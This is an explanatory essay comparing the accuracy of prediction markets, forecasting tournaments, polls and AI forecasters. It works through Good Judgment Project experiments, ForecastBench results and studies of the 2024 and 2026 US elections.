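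| Arrangement | Ana | Cara | Ben | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament paying by score | +$47 | +$47 | $0 | −$94 |
| Group bet | +$23.50 | +$23.50 | −$47 | $0 |
| LMSR market starting at 50% | +$47 | $0 | $0 | −$47 |

The tournament's sponsor pays both Ana and Cara for the same information, and would pay again for each additional copy. If the line were late, Ana and Cara would each owe $92, though real tournaments don't try to collect such debts. Metaculus is free to enter and divides a fixed prize pool, so its cost is known in advance, but copiers can take some of the money from people who did the work. The group bet costs a sponsor nothing because Ben pays all the winnings, but Cara's copy halves Ana's gain. The market pays only the first person to trade on the information, and with *b* at $100 its sponsor can't lose more than $69, however many people trade.

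These differences also affect when Ana can share her news without reducing her own reward. In the market, she can tell everyone as soon as she has traded, because later trades don't change what her contracts pay. Under Metaculus's Peer score, she gains a little more for every day that the other forecasters haven't adjusted their forecasts, so she has a reason to keep it to herself. In a bet, she has to keep quiet until Ben has signed.

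## Which method is most accurate on the same questions?

When researchers have put the same questions to markets and tournaments, neither method has consistently been more accurate. Accuracy has depended more on who took part and how the organizers combined the forecasts.

A fair comparison must use the same questions on the same days, since a tournament with easy questions will get better scores than a market with hard ones. It also needs similar people in both groups, and random assignment is the best way to get them. The largest experiments of this kind come from the Good Judgment Project. Its Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.5.

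### The first large experiment

Pavel Atanasov, then a researcher at the project, and his colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls for *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). Traders used an order book and competed on play-money earnings. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores. The two groups forecast 261 events over two seasons. Teams had up to 15 members, and the researchers excluded superforecasters from the comparison, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

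In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the polls. When the researchers used a weighted and recalibrated average instead, the team polls beat the market, with the biggest lead at the start of long questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10–20%.

Atanasov thinks the polls won partly because the formula that combines forecasts can use signs of skill, such as a tendency to update often and in small steps. In a market, those signs have an effect only after they have led to profits. Traders also have to judge when they know more than others so that they can bet more, and he found that they often judge this badly. In the polls, people who called themselves experts on a topic weren't reliably more accurate than others.

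The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking for probabilities, however, because members of the winning teams could share information while traders worked alone. Teamwork probably accounts for some of the difference. *The Good Judgment Project*, an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 forecasters by Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, found that teams and markets both beat averages of individual forecasts.

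### Asking traders what they believe

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) compared markets and polls using the same people. In the tournament's third season, 535 traders had to state their probability each time they placed an order, and they saw the same prices and offers while doing both. The 113 yes-or-no questions stayed open for 102 days on average and included whether Angela Merkel would win another term and whether China would seize a disputed shoal.

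The researchers used a formula with settings from an earlier season to combine the stated beliefs. The table shows how the score improved at each step.

| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted mainly by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
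| Average of the market price and the extremized beliefs | 0.210 |

The extremized figure is a fairer comparison with the market price than the simple average, because a market price also gives more influence to recent opinions and to successful traders. The simple average alone would make trading look much better than asking people for forecasts.

The paper describes that figure as 12% better than the market price, but the scores in the table, 0.227 and 0.210, give an improvement of about 7.5%. A 12% improvement would require a score of 0.200. The paper also translates the two scores into probabilities of 66.3% and 67.6% for the right answer, which match the table. The corrigendum, *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2023), replaces a graph but leaves the 12% unchanged. Whichever percentage is right, the difference could easily be luck. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap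 at least this large would appear about 15% of the time.

The average of prices and beliefs clearly beat prices alone. It scored better on 85% of the questions, and an advantage this large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Its overall score was the same as that of beliefs alone, but its advantage over prices was steadier from one question to the next because the average moves with the price.

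Averaging two forecasts also brings an automatic benefit. If the price is *p*, the combined belief is *b*, and the outcome *o* is 1 or 0, then

((*p* + *b*)/2 − *o*)² = ½(*p* − *o*)² + ½(*b* − *o*)² − ¼(*p* − *b*)².

The average of two forecasts always scores better than the average of their two scores, by an amount that depends on how far apart the forecasts are. Here the two scores average 0.2185 and the averaged forecast scored 0.210, which implies that prices and traders' stated beliefs typically differed by about 13 percentage points. Dana and colleagues conclude that traders' statements contained information that was not reflected in the price. That is probably right, but some of the gain may come from smoothing out erratic prices, since the price was the last trade before midnight.

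Beliefs were more accurate than prices in the first half of each question's duration, scoring 0.232 against 0.271. In the second half, prices were slightly more accurate, scoring 0.185 against 0.191. Beliefs also did better relative to prices when the spread between bids and asks was wide. An organizer who finds it burdensome to collect beliefs could therefore ask for them only at the beginning. In a simulation that used beliefs for just the first 30 days, the mix scored 0.218, which achieved about half of the full improvement.

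These results show that a company already running a market can improve its forecasts by adding one question to the order form, asking traders what they believe. This is not evidence that a poll could replace the market, because the traders could see the price before they stated a belief.

### Order books and automatic market makers

Those traders used an order book, and the type of market affected accuracy. Also in the third season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,340 people to either an order book or an automatic market maker using the LMSR, and gave both groups the same 147 questions. The LMSR market was more accurate, scoring 0.211 against the order book's 0.245, a 14% improvement that would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

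Both markets had around 300 orders per question. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life, but it was almost as accurate as the other market by the time questions resolved. Hanson predicted this when he designed the LMSR for thin markets, although the link with the number of traders was weak and people chose which questions to trade.

The laboratory study *Prediction markets* (Healy, 2010) compared an order book with three alternatives when traders were few and the information was complex. The order book was less accurate than an iterated poll, in which people give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise.

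The type of market also helps explain why later results differ from those of 2017. In the earlier experiment, team polls were more accurate than a market that used an order book. When the project ran team polls alongside a market that used a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) in its last season, the difference in accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

### Elite forecasters

That last season had 136 questions and four groups. The elite groups consisted of superforecasters, the top 2% from earlier seasons. All the teams' forecasts went through the full weighting and extremizing formula.

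| Group | People | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traders, LMSR market | 404 | 0.215 |
| Ordinary forecasters in teams | 430 | 0.203 |
| Elite traders, LMSR market | 122 | 0.173 |
| Elite forecasters in teams | 139 | 0.156 |

Using elite forecasters improved the score by about 0.045, three times the 0.015 difference between polls and markets. The elite groups were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't (discrimination), but they weren't much better calibrated than the ordinary groups.

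Selection also made the choice of formula less important. A plain average of the elite teams' forecasts scored 0.166, better than the full formula's score with three times as many ordinary people. Even two elite teams, with about 26 members in total, averaged 0.176.

The researchers randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to a method, but not elite ones. Returning superforecasters could choose, and 85 of 107 stayed with team polls. Most newly promoted ones stayed with the method they had qualified in. As a result, at least 61% of the elite team members had already spent a season among the elite, compared with 18% of the elite traders. This probably helped the polls, because returning superforecasters had been individually more accurate than new ones in the previous season. The elite market's prices were also too cautious. Extremizing them, using the setting that had worked best on the previous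 season's prices, improved their score from 0.173 to 0.161, which removed most of the gap with the team polls.

The comparison between elite and ordinary groups also has a problem, because the ordinary groups had lost their best members to the elite and 62% of the people in them were new that season. An organizer with a large crowd could keep everyone and give the top 2% more weight, rather than keep only the top 2%, but the experiment didn't test this. Superforecasters also worked harder, answering more than 70% of the questions on average and making over five forecasts on each. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks past performance first among the factors associated with accuracy, followed by making more predictions on the same question and spending longer on them.

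Both polls and markets can identify skilled forecasters. Poll rankings were more stable from one season to the next, with a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.20 for market earnings. This is not surprising, since a single large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's earnings for the season. But people who reached the top 2% as traders did just as well as other new superforecasters when they all joined the same team polls. That comparison included only 21 traders, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

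Robin Hanson accepts the finding but not its use in public institutions. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, he points out that the same reasoning would let only the top 2% of would-be speculators trade stocks. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, and insiders would press for rules that favored them. Elite traders also make most of their profits from weaker ones, so a market without weaker traders might need a subsidy. He is more open to elite-only markets inside a private organization, where a manager can choose the forecasters and has no reason to mislead herself. One reader added that finding the elite requires an open contest. Another noted that Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the study, founded a company that sells forecasts.

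### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were about 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts. Penn Today repeats it, and the 2024 paper on elite forecasters cites the study behind it as evidence that superforecasters beat analysts who had classified information.

technicalities and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, traced the claim to an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. That study compared the analysts' internal prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate formula, which had a score about 35% better. But the formula drew on a large pool of ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that Mellers and Tetlock founded, later confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

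The analysts' forecasts came from a market, while the project's came from a weighted and extremized poll. When both groups used markets, the project's traders and the analysts were about equally accurate. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. So the 30% figure partly reflects how the forecasts were combined, and nobody knows how well the analysts would have done with the same formula. The review found only one study that compared the combined forecasts of a crowd of forecasters with those of a crowd of experts. In that study, also unpublished, the forecasters were about 3% better.

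### Forecasting scientific replications

Scientists have also tested markets and surveys on predicting whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the experiment. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Researchers first answered a survey about each finding, then traded for about two weeks in LMSR markets that paid real money.

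If we count a forecast above 50% as a prediction that the finding will replicate, the markets were right on 75 findings (73%) and the average survey answer on 68 (66%). Since 50 of the findings replicated, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 51% of the time. The markets' lead of seven findings could easily be due to chance. Five of the seven come from a single psychology project, and the methods tied in two of the other projects.

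Both methods were too optimistic, giving findings just over a 60% chance of replicating on average, when 49% did. Pessimistic forecasts were therefore much more reliable than optimistic ones. Of the 31 findings that markets priced below 50 cents, only three replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed to. Some of the findings that failed may still be true, because two of the projects used samples that could miss a small but real effect.

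The markets did significantly better on a finer measure, the average gap between forecast and outcome, which was 0.384 for prices and 0.423 for the surveys. Because the gaps are not squared, forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating. Market prices were further from 50% than survey averages, so this measure would have favored them even if they contained no extra information.

The researchers also tried counting each survey answer as a vote for or against replication, which produces more extreme forecasts. That reduced the surveys' gap to 0.39, almost level with the markets. As in the intelligence tournament, much of the apparent difference between markets and surveys came from how the researchers combined the answers. The markets also had an advantage because the same people traded after filling in the survey, when they had had more time to think and could see one another's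 trades.

### Real money and larger crowds

The tournament's markets used play money and a few hundred traders, and Atanasov acknowledged that real money and thousands of traders might have improved them. American football offers a partial test. Dana and colleagues cite a comparison of thousands of games in which betting markets were only slightly more accurate than opinion polls. But fans see the betting odds constantly, so poll respondents may have repeated them.

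Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket, a large real-money market, on whether four central banks, including the Federal Reserve, would raise, hold or cut interest rates at their meetings. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159. The superforecasters did better on 76% of days.

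This evidence fills a gap left by the earlier experiments, but it comes from the company selling the forecasts. Counting each day separately also makes the sample look bigger than it is. If Polymarket's price is too low for a month before one meeting, that counts as about 30 wins for the superforecasters, although they were right about only one decision. Superforecasters can also look up the market price before they answer, so they may be improving on Polymarket's forecast rather than forecasting independently.

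### Personal bets

There is no comparable test of personal bets. One reason is that a bet's odds can't be scored as a forecast, because they depend partly on bargaining and don't show either person's probability. People also choose what to bet on and against whom, so bettors face different sets of questions. This is why Bryan Caplan's winning streak can't be compared with a market's record.

A researcher could avoid these problems by pairing people at random, giving every pair the same questions and having them use the Even Odds rule. Ana and Ben's odds would then imply a probability of 65%. If the tram line opens on time, that forecast scores 0.12 on the 0 to 1 scale, while their individual forecasts score 0.145 on average. So a pair's odds would usually be more accurate than the forecast of a randomly chosen bettor. But they would still be a plain average of two people's forecasts, and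 in the tournament even plain averages of hundreds of forecasts were less accurate than market prices.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can now enter the same contests. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why early claims that they matched superforecasters were unreliable. Some studies used too few questions. Others used questions about events already covered in the model's training data, or let the model find online articles written after the outcome.

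ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions, avoids these problems by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. In its first round, in summer 2024, superforecasters had a combined Brier score of 0.096 on the 0 to 1 scale. The median forecast of a group from the general public scored 0.121, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.122 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.133. The best model did about as well as the public group and clearly worse than the superforecasters.

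Those models are long out of date. In the same test, a model's accuracy rose with its general ability and with the computing power used to train it, and both have increased greatly since. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, according to Asterisk. If that projection was right, the best systems are now about level with superforecasters or slightly ahead.

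Metaculus also compares AI systems with people. It combines the best systems from its bot tournaments into a single forecast and compares it with the forecasts of about ten human experts on roughly 100 questions. Lee and colleagues report that by mid-2025, newer models were consistently and significantly beating older ones in this series. One winning system improved its forecasts by also answering related questions. Language models often give inconsistent probabilities, such as chances of an event happening before and after a date that add up to more than 100%. For a question about whether the economy would first shrink in the fall, the system also estimated the chances for summer and winter, which made such errors easier to correct.

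There is less evidence on how AI systems compare with markets. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, says the system it entered in a play-money market in January 2024 outperformed most human traders, although it used models that now seem primitive. But beating most traders is much easier than beating the market price, which already reflects the best traders' bets.

### Do cheap forecasters weaken the case for markets?

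The Good Judgment Project's polls matched or beat its prediction markets. Active participants received a gift card, usually worth $250, however accurate they were, and they competed for a place on a leaderboard and an invitation to join the superforecasters. Even before AI systems could forecast well, this result weakened the common argument for markets that people won't do careful research or reveal what they know unless they can profit from it. The participants were unusually motivated volunteers, though, and most people would not spend months forecasting for a gift card.

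An AI system needs no incentive to forecast. It can answer questions that would never attract enough traders, including confidential ones, and can explain its answers. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations in 2021 averaged only $8,000 in trading, according to Asterisk. A week before the Omicron variant hit Germany, one of them put the chance of a surge in cases there at 3%, and cases then surged. The Asterisk essay suggests that chatbots may become the main way people get forecasts, partly because they avoid thin trading and insider trading. Its writer runs FutureSearch, which sells such forecasts, but the point about neglected questions is strong.

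An AI forecast can also make a market cheaper to run. In the LMSR market with *b* = 250, Ana could expect to gain $48 by moving the price from 50 to 80 cents. If the operator instead opens the market at 65 cents, based on an AI model's forecast of 65%, her expected gain falls to about $14. The operator no longer pays her for reading reports that the model can also process. But if she would need to spend a day at the construction site to learn that the line is ahead of schedule, $14 may not be enough to make her go, and the price would then stay at 65 cents.

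Markets are therefore most valuable when someone has information that isn't public. If a tram engineer has told nobody what she knows, a model can't use that information, but a market gives her a reason to trade on it, whether or not she should be allowed to. Where all the useful information is public, as with many economic statistics, paying people to trade looks much harder to justify.

Hanson's worry about elite forecasters also applies to AI. Someone has to choose the model and word the question, and people who distrust that person will distrust the forecast. Models may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten systems could be little better evidence than one system's forecast. Lee and colleagues add that people could mislead a forecasting system, for instance by planting false information for it to find. In an open market, people and other AI systems can bet against a model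 they think is wrong.

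## How accurate are the large public markets, and why?

On average, prices on the large public markets closely match how often events happen, but they are more accurate on some subjects than others. The best-known comparisons come from elections and rest on much less evidence than one might expect from the number of contests.

### A million forecasts

In the largest study so far, published in PNAS in October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money market. The questions spanned ten years and twelve fields, with horizons from hours to years. Events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, a result Tabarrok (2026) praised in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

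Forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). They became more accurate after that mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. To see how accuracy can rise while calibration stays the same, we can split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by price. If *n* of the *N* forecasts have the price *p*, *o* is the share of those events that happened, and *ō* is the share of all events that happened, then

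Brier score = Σ(*n*/*N*)(*p* − *o*)² − Σ(*n*/*N*)(*o* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

The first part is the calibration error. The second measures discrimination and lowers the score. The third depends only on the events, so forecasters can't change it. The table applies the formula to 1,000 contracts, half of which pay out.

| Prices | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
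| All at 50 cents | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half at 60 cents, half at 40 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Half at 90 cents, half at 10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Half at $1, half at zero, with 1% wrong | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.01 |

The first three sets of prices are perfectly calibrated, but only the third is of much use. The last set is slightly miscalibrated and by far the most informative. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, uses a similar example to argue that calibration is a poor standard, and he was annoyed by the attention the PNAS study received. His objection applies most strongly to the study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, which suggested that people may be able to know the future earlier and more broadly than is often assumed. Being calibrated early can't establish that, because the basketball forecaster who always says 50% is also calibrated a year in advance.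 The published abstract is more cautious.

Errors can also cancel out in a large average. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those of events related to elections. Suppose conflict contracts priced at 30 cents pay out 25% of the time and election contracts at the same price pay out 35% of the time. With equal numbers of each, contracts at 30 cents would appear perfectly calibrated, although both groups are off by five percentage points.

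Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, reached a compatible result from 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Calibration varied with the field, the time remaining and the size of the trade. To interpret a price of 70 cents, a reader therefore needs the record of similar contracts at a similar stage. That record may become outdated, because traders who learn that conflict contracts are overpriced can profit by selling them, which pushes the price down until the error is gone.

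### Comparing prices with other forecasts

A better way to test whether a price contains information is to compare it with the best forecast people could get elsewhere. Weather suits this test unusually well because the same question comes up every day and official forecasts are good. Kalshi lists contracts on ranges of the next day's high temperature, such as 82–83°F, and their prices together give a probability for each range. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) covers five years of these markets in seven US cities.

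In six of the seven cities, the market was more accurate than the National Blend of Models, the best single public forecast. Across all the cities, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than the forecast's after one hour of trading. Between official updates, the public forecast moved four times as far toward the market as the market moved toward it. Traders therefore seem to have had information, perhaps from their own models, that the public forecast took longer to incorporate, and are unlikely to have just copied the forecasters.

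Traders have also done well on business and economic data. Kung, Jensen and two colleagues found that prediction markets correctly predicted 78% of company earnings results a day in advance, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts, according to City AM. Traders have an advantage in this comparison because they can read the analysts' forecasts and then add any later news. Crane and Strumpf cite research that found Kalshi at least as accurate on inflation and unemployment as the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg.

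Infectious disease is a clear exception. Dudley and Magdaleno found that market prices were less accurate than simple statistical rules (*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, 2026). They note that traders usually lack expertise in epidemiology. Few people trade on disease (Kalshi's COVID-19 markets in 2021, for example, were small), so an expert could win little money.

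In his own comparisons across several fields, Decker found that markets consistently beat every forecast except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. In geopolitics, the markets also did better than ViEWS, Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths. He can't say how much the markets add to public knowledge, because nobody knows which forecasts people would have used without them.

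### The 2024 US election

Throughout the fall of 2024, markets gave Donald Trump a better chance than the leading statistical models did, which turn polls into probabilities. Many critics blamed the traders, who were mostly young men. Crane and Strumpf used the 0 to 1 version of the Brier score to score both kinds of forecast every day from October 7 to Election Day, then averaged the results. The first five rows of the table are betting markets or bookmakers, and the last three are models.

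| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | – |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 | – | – |
| UK bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | – | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
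| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

Every market beat every model in the national race, but this was one event, and the scores mostly reflect how strongly each forecaster favored Trump, who won. Polymarket put him at 59.5% on average, and a constant forecast of 59.5% would have scored 0.164. The models put him at 50% or 51%. If Kamala Harris had won, the same forecasts would have scored worse for Polymarket than for the models, at about 0.35 and 0.25.

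The result should therefore change our minds only a little. If you thought before the election that 59.5% and 50.5% were equally likely to be the right probability of a Trump victory, his win should raise your confidence in the 59.5% figure from 50% to 54%, because a win is slightly more likely under that figure.

Kalshi beat both models in all seven battleground states, but these were not seven independent tests. Trump won all seven, and the forces that helped him in Michigan also helped him in Wisconsin. A forecaster who put his chances a few points higher in every state would have scored better in all of them. In the Senate races, where the winners came from both parties, Kalshi and Polymarket scored almost the same as FiveThirtyEight.

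Crane and Strumpf also tested profitability, partly because an average of daily Brier scores can reward a model that drifts predictably toward the eventual winner. They imagined a trader who trusts a model's forecast and buys one contract on Kalshi each day, on whichever side is underpriced according to the model. In the national race, such a trader lost between 92% and 100% of the money staked. This result is not decisive, because a trader following The Economist's model kept buying Harris contracts, which all became worthless together when she lost. If she had won, the trader would have more than doubled his money.

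In the House races, however, FiveThirtyEight's model beat Kalshi in 20 of the 24 districts. Kalshi's score of 0.241 was barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time, and a trader who followed the model would have made 58 cents on each dollar. Kalshi had opened these contracts only six days before the election, and they attracted $236,000 in total, or less than $10,000 per district. The Senate contracts attracted about forty times as much. With so little to win, few people had a reason to study a single House district. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge, though, that the sample is too small to rule out bad luck.

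Kalshi supplied the trading records for the study, and the study supports the company's case for election markets. This matters more for the findings about individual traders, which outsiders can't check without the same records, than for the scores, which outsiders can check using public prices and election results.

### Why another study ranked Polymarket last

Clinton and Huang (2025) also compared platforms in the 2024 election cycle and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026), they found that Polymarket, the platform with the most attention and the deepest trading, was the least accurate. Polymarket has the best score in three of the columns above.

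The two studies measure different things. Clinton and Huang judged each platform on the political markets it listed, which differed between platforms. A platform with many close or obscure questions will look worse than one that lists only a few prominent races, even if its traders are equally good. Crane and Strumpf avoided this problem by comparing forecasters on the same contests and, in most cases, the same days.

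The choice of score also matters. Clinton and Huang counted how often prices favored the right outcome, so a 53% forecast for Trump earns as much credit as a 60% forecast. A Brier score gives the 60% forecast a better score if Trump wins and a worse one if he loses. Polymarket led in the national race entirely because it priced Trump higher, which may have been partly due to one trader's huge position. We therefore can't infer from either ranking which platform would be more accurate in the next election. Clinton and Huang's ranking includes more questions but doesn't control for their difficulty. Crane and Strumpf's does, but it depends heavily on one night's results.

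### Do limits on betting make prices worse?

PredictIt's national score fell between those of the other markets and the models, and Crane and Strumpf blame its $850 limit. If 1,000 fans each bet $50 on an overpriced candidate, one well-funded trader on an exchange without a limit could bet $50,000 against them. On PredictIt, betting that much would take 59 traders at the limit, and each would have less reason to do the research.

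High fees can have a similar effect. In 2020, fees and position limits kept PredictIt's prices for near-certain winners below $1, because correcting them wasn't worth the cost. Someone trading on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts could have made money only on those contracts.

However, the 2024 accuracy figures are weak evidence against limits. PredictIt's poor national score came from putting Trump at 53% instead of 57–60%, which is again a difference on a single event. The two exchanges' scores were much closer in the other contests they both listed. PredictIt scored 0.193 in Georgia and Wisconsin, compared with Kalshi's 0.182, and 0.119 in two Senate races, compared with Kalshi's 0.117.

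The Iowa Electronic Markets have an even tighter limit of $500, and Nechepurenko cites a long-run study in which their forecasts beat polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Polls are easier to beat than the models, which correct for known problems with polls. Still, the Iowa record suggests that a market can forecast well with small stakes, and that a limit does the most harm when many people want to bet for reasons unrelated to information.

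### The 2026 midterms

A New York Times analysis of the 2026 midterms found that for most of the campaign the markets performed no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). They did better as Election Day approached and the polls went out of date. Crane and Strumpf's comparison covers only the last month of the 2024 campaign, so both analyses are consistent with the markets gaining an advantage late, when traders can react to news that no poll has yet measured.

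Forecasters who don't trade can also react to late news. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. The company's superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that Mary Peltola wins the Alaska race, which was too close to call at publication. If she loses, the scores are 0.108 and 0.130.

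The company was judging its own product, which came out ahead because it gave higher odds to the party that did well. The table shows five races that Democrats won.

| State | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 84% | 75% |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% |
| Iowa | 52% | 43% |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% |

These five differences account for all of the superforecasters' lead. Polymarket's forecasts were closer in Maine and Nebraska. Had the polls been wrong in the other direction, Republicans might have won several of the close races, and Polymarket's lower odds for Democrats would have looked well judged. The 2024 comparison had the same problem, except that the market came out ahead. Researchers would need data from many elections, not just many races, to establish which method is better.

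### Who makes the prices accurate?

Critics in 2024 were right that traders didn't resemble voters, but wrong about which way the traders leaned. Weighted by the money they traded, Kalshi's users came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, but 60% of the money went on Republican positions. Among people who made ten trades or fewer, men were less likely than women to back Republicans, and men and women made a profit about equally often.

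This supports the marginal trader hypothesis. People who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume, and they put 64% of their money in the main contract on Trump. They had the highest returns of any group, while people who made a single trade, mostly on Harris, had the lowest. But anyone who had backed Trump would look skilled, because he won. Better evidence is that, among people who made more than 100 trades, about four-fifths of the volume came from traders who held both sides of a contract at different times, as we would expect of people who care more about the price than the candidate.

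Older elections suggest that a market can be accurate even if its traders don't resemble voters. Crane and Strumpf matched 80 people who bet on the 1900 election in New York to census records. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Their market still priced that election accurately. Crane and Strumpf also cite a study by Eric Zitzewitz of election betting from 1880 to 2025, which found that neither left-wing nor right-wing candidates tended to be overpriced. Because the study spans so many elections, it is stronger evidence against political bias than anything from 2024 alone.

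Researchers have to follow traders across many unrelated events to find out whether some are skilled. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, the study of Polymarket accounts that City AM described. According to the Jerusalem Post, the data cover $13.76 billion of trading on 98,906 events between 2023 and 2025. The researchers compared each trader's results with what the same trades would have earned if a coin toss had decided whether to buy or sell.

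*Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) classified 3.1% of 1.72 million accounts as skilled, or about 53,000 people if each has one account. Another 0.1% were market makers, who constantly post offers to buy and sell. Together, these two groups took over 30% of the profits. Among so many accounts, thousands will beat a coin toss by luck, but luck alone wouldn't explain why 44% of the skilled accounts stayed skilled in a second sample.

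### Who pays for the accuracy?

More than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the 2026 midterms lost money, according to an analysis reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. The top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, or roughly $23 million.

These figures don't mean that 1% of traders were skilled. Some traders will make the most money even if none are skilled, and in a single election, many of the biggest winners will simply have made a large bet on the right party. That is probably one reason the top 1% of winners take a much larger share of profits than the accounts Gómez-Cram and colleagues classified as skilled.

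The people who lose money in these markets pay for forecasts that everyone else reads for free. Some may consider their losses a fair price for an evening's entertainment. Others presumably believed the advertisements, and market operators have little reason to correct their mistakes because the markets depend on them.

### Does more money make prices more accurate?

In theory, a larger market could be more accurate because it offers bigger rewards for research, or less accurate because it may attract more people who trade for fun. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that a small market without such traders may perform better, which is an argument for companies to let only informed employees trade.

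Comparing large markets with small ones can't show whether size improves accuracy, because people trade more on events that interest them, and those events may be easier or harder to predict. Decker found no general tendency for larger markets to be more accurate, then looked for cases in which markets had received money by chance.

Researchers can follow a Polymarket account from one market to another and see where winners bet their money. Suppose two people take opposite sides of an election priced at 50 cents. One also trades on New York weather, and the other on Cleveland basketball. At those odds, who wins is a matter of luck. Winners tend to put much of the money into the kinds of markets they already use, so if the weather trader wins, more money goes into weather markets for reasons unrelated to the weather.

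Some markets receive more of these windfalls on average because their regular traders bet more elsewhere. Decker therefore simulated the election and other events many times with random outcomes, calculated how much extra money each market would typically receive, and subtracted that amount, leaving only the differences due to luck. He found that extra money had no effect on prices in the short run, so it had no effect on accuracy.

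This is what should happen if skilled traders have already corrected the price. As Decker recognizes, it doesn't rule out a longer-term effect. A stranger's lucky win last week won't lead a trader to build a better weather model, but expecting large profits from weather markets for years to come might.

Real money may not be necessary for accuracy. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money market, reports that its Brier scores and calibration are about as good as those of Polymarket and Kalshi, at a fraction of the cost. Its questions don't seem to have been trivial, since someone who always predicted no change on the yes-or-no questions would have done worse than chance. But similar scores imply similar skill only if the questions were similarly hard, and the company has an obvious interest in the result.

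### Which questions attract the money?

Traders choose questions they enjoy betting on, which are often not the ones the public most needs forecast. Dan Schwarz, who wrote the Asterisk essay, sorted the 6,797 potentially useful markets he found on Kalshi and Polymarket by how a reader might use them. The table shows the four largest uses by trading volume.

| Use | Markets | Total trading | Median per market | Where the money went |
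|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | $82,000 | Geopolitical risks more than any other kind |
| Predicting policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $30,000 | 47% on a government shutdown, one possible Federal Reserve nominee and a TikTok ban |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | $13,000 | 85% on US interest rates |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | $44,200 | Two-thirds on the Epstein files |

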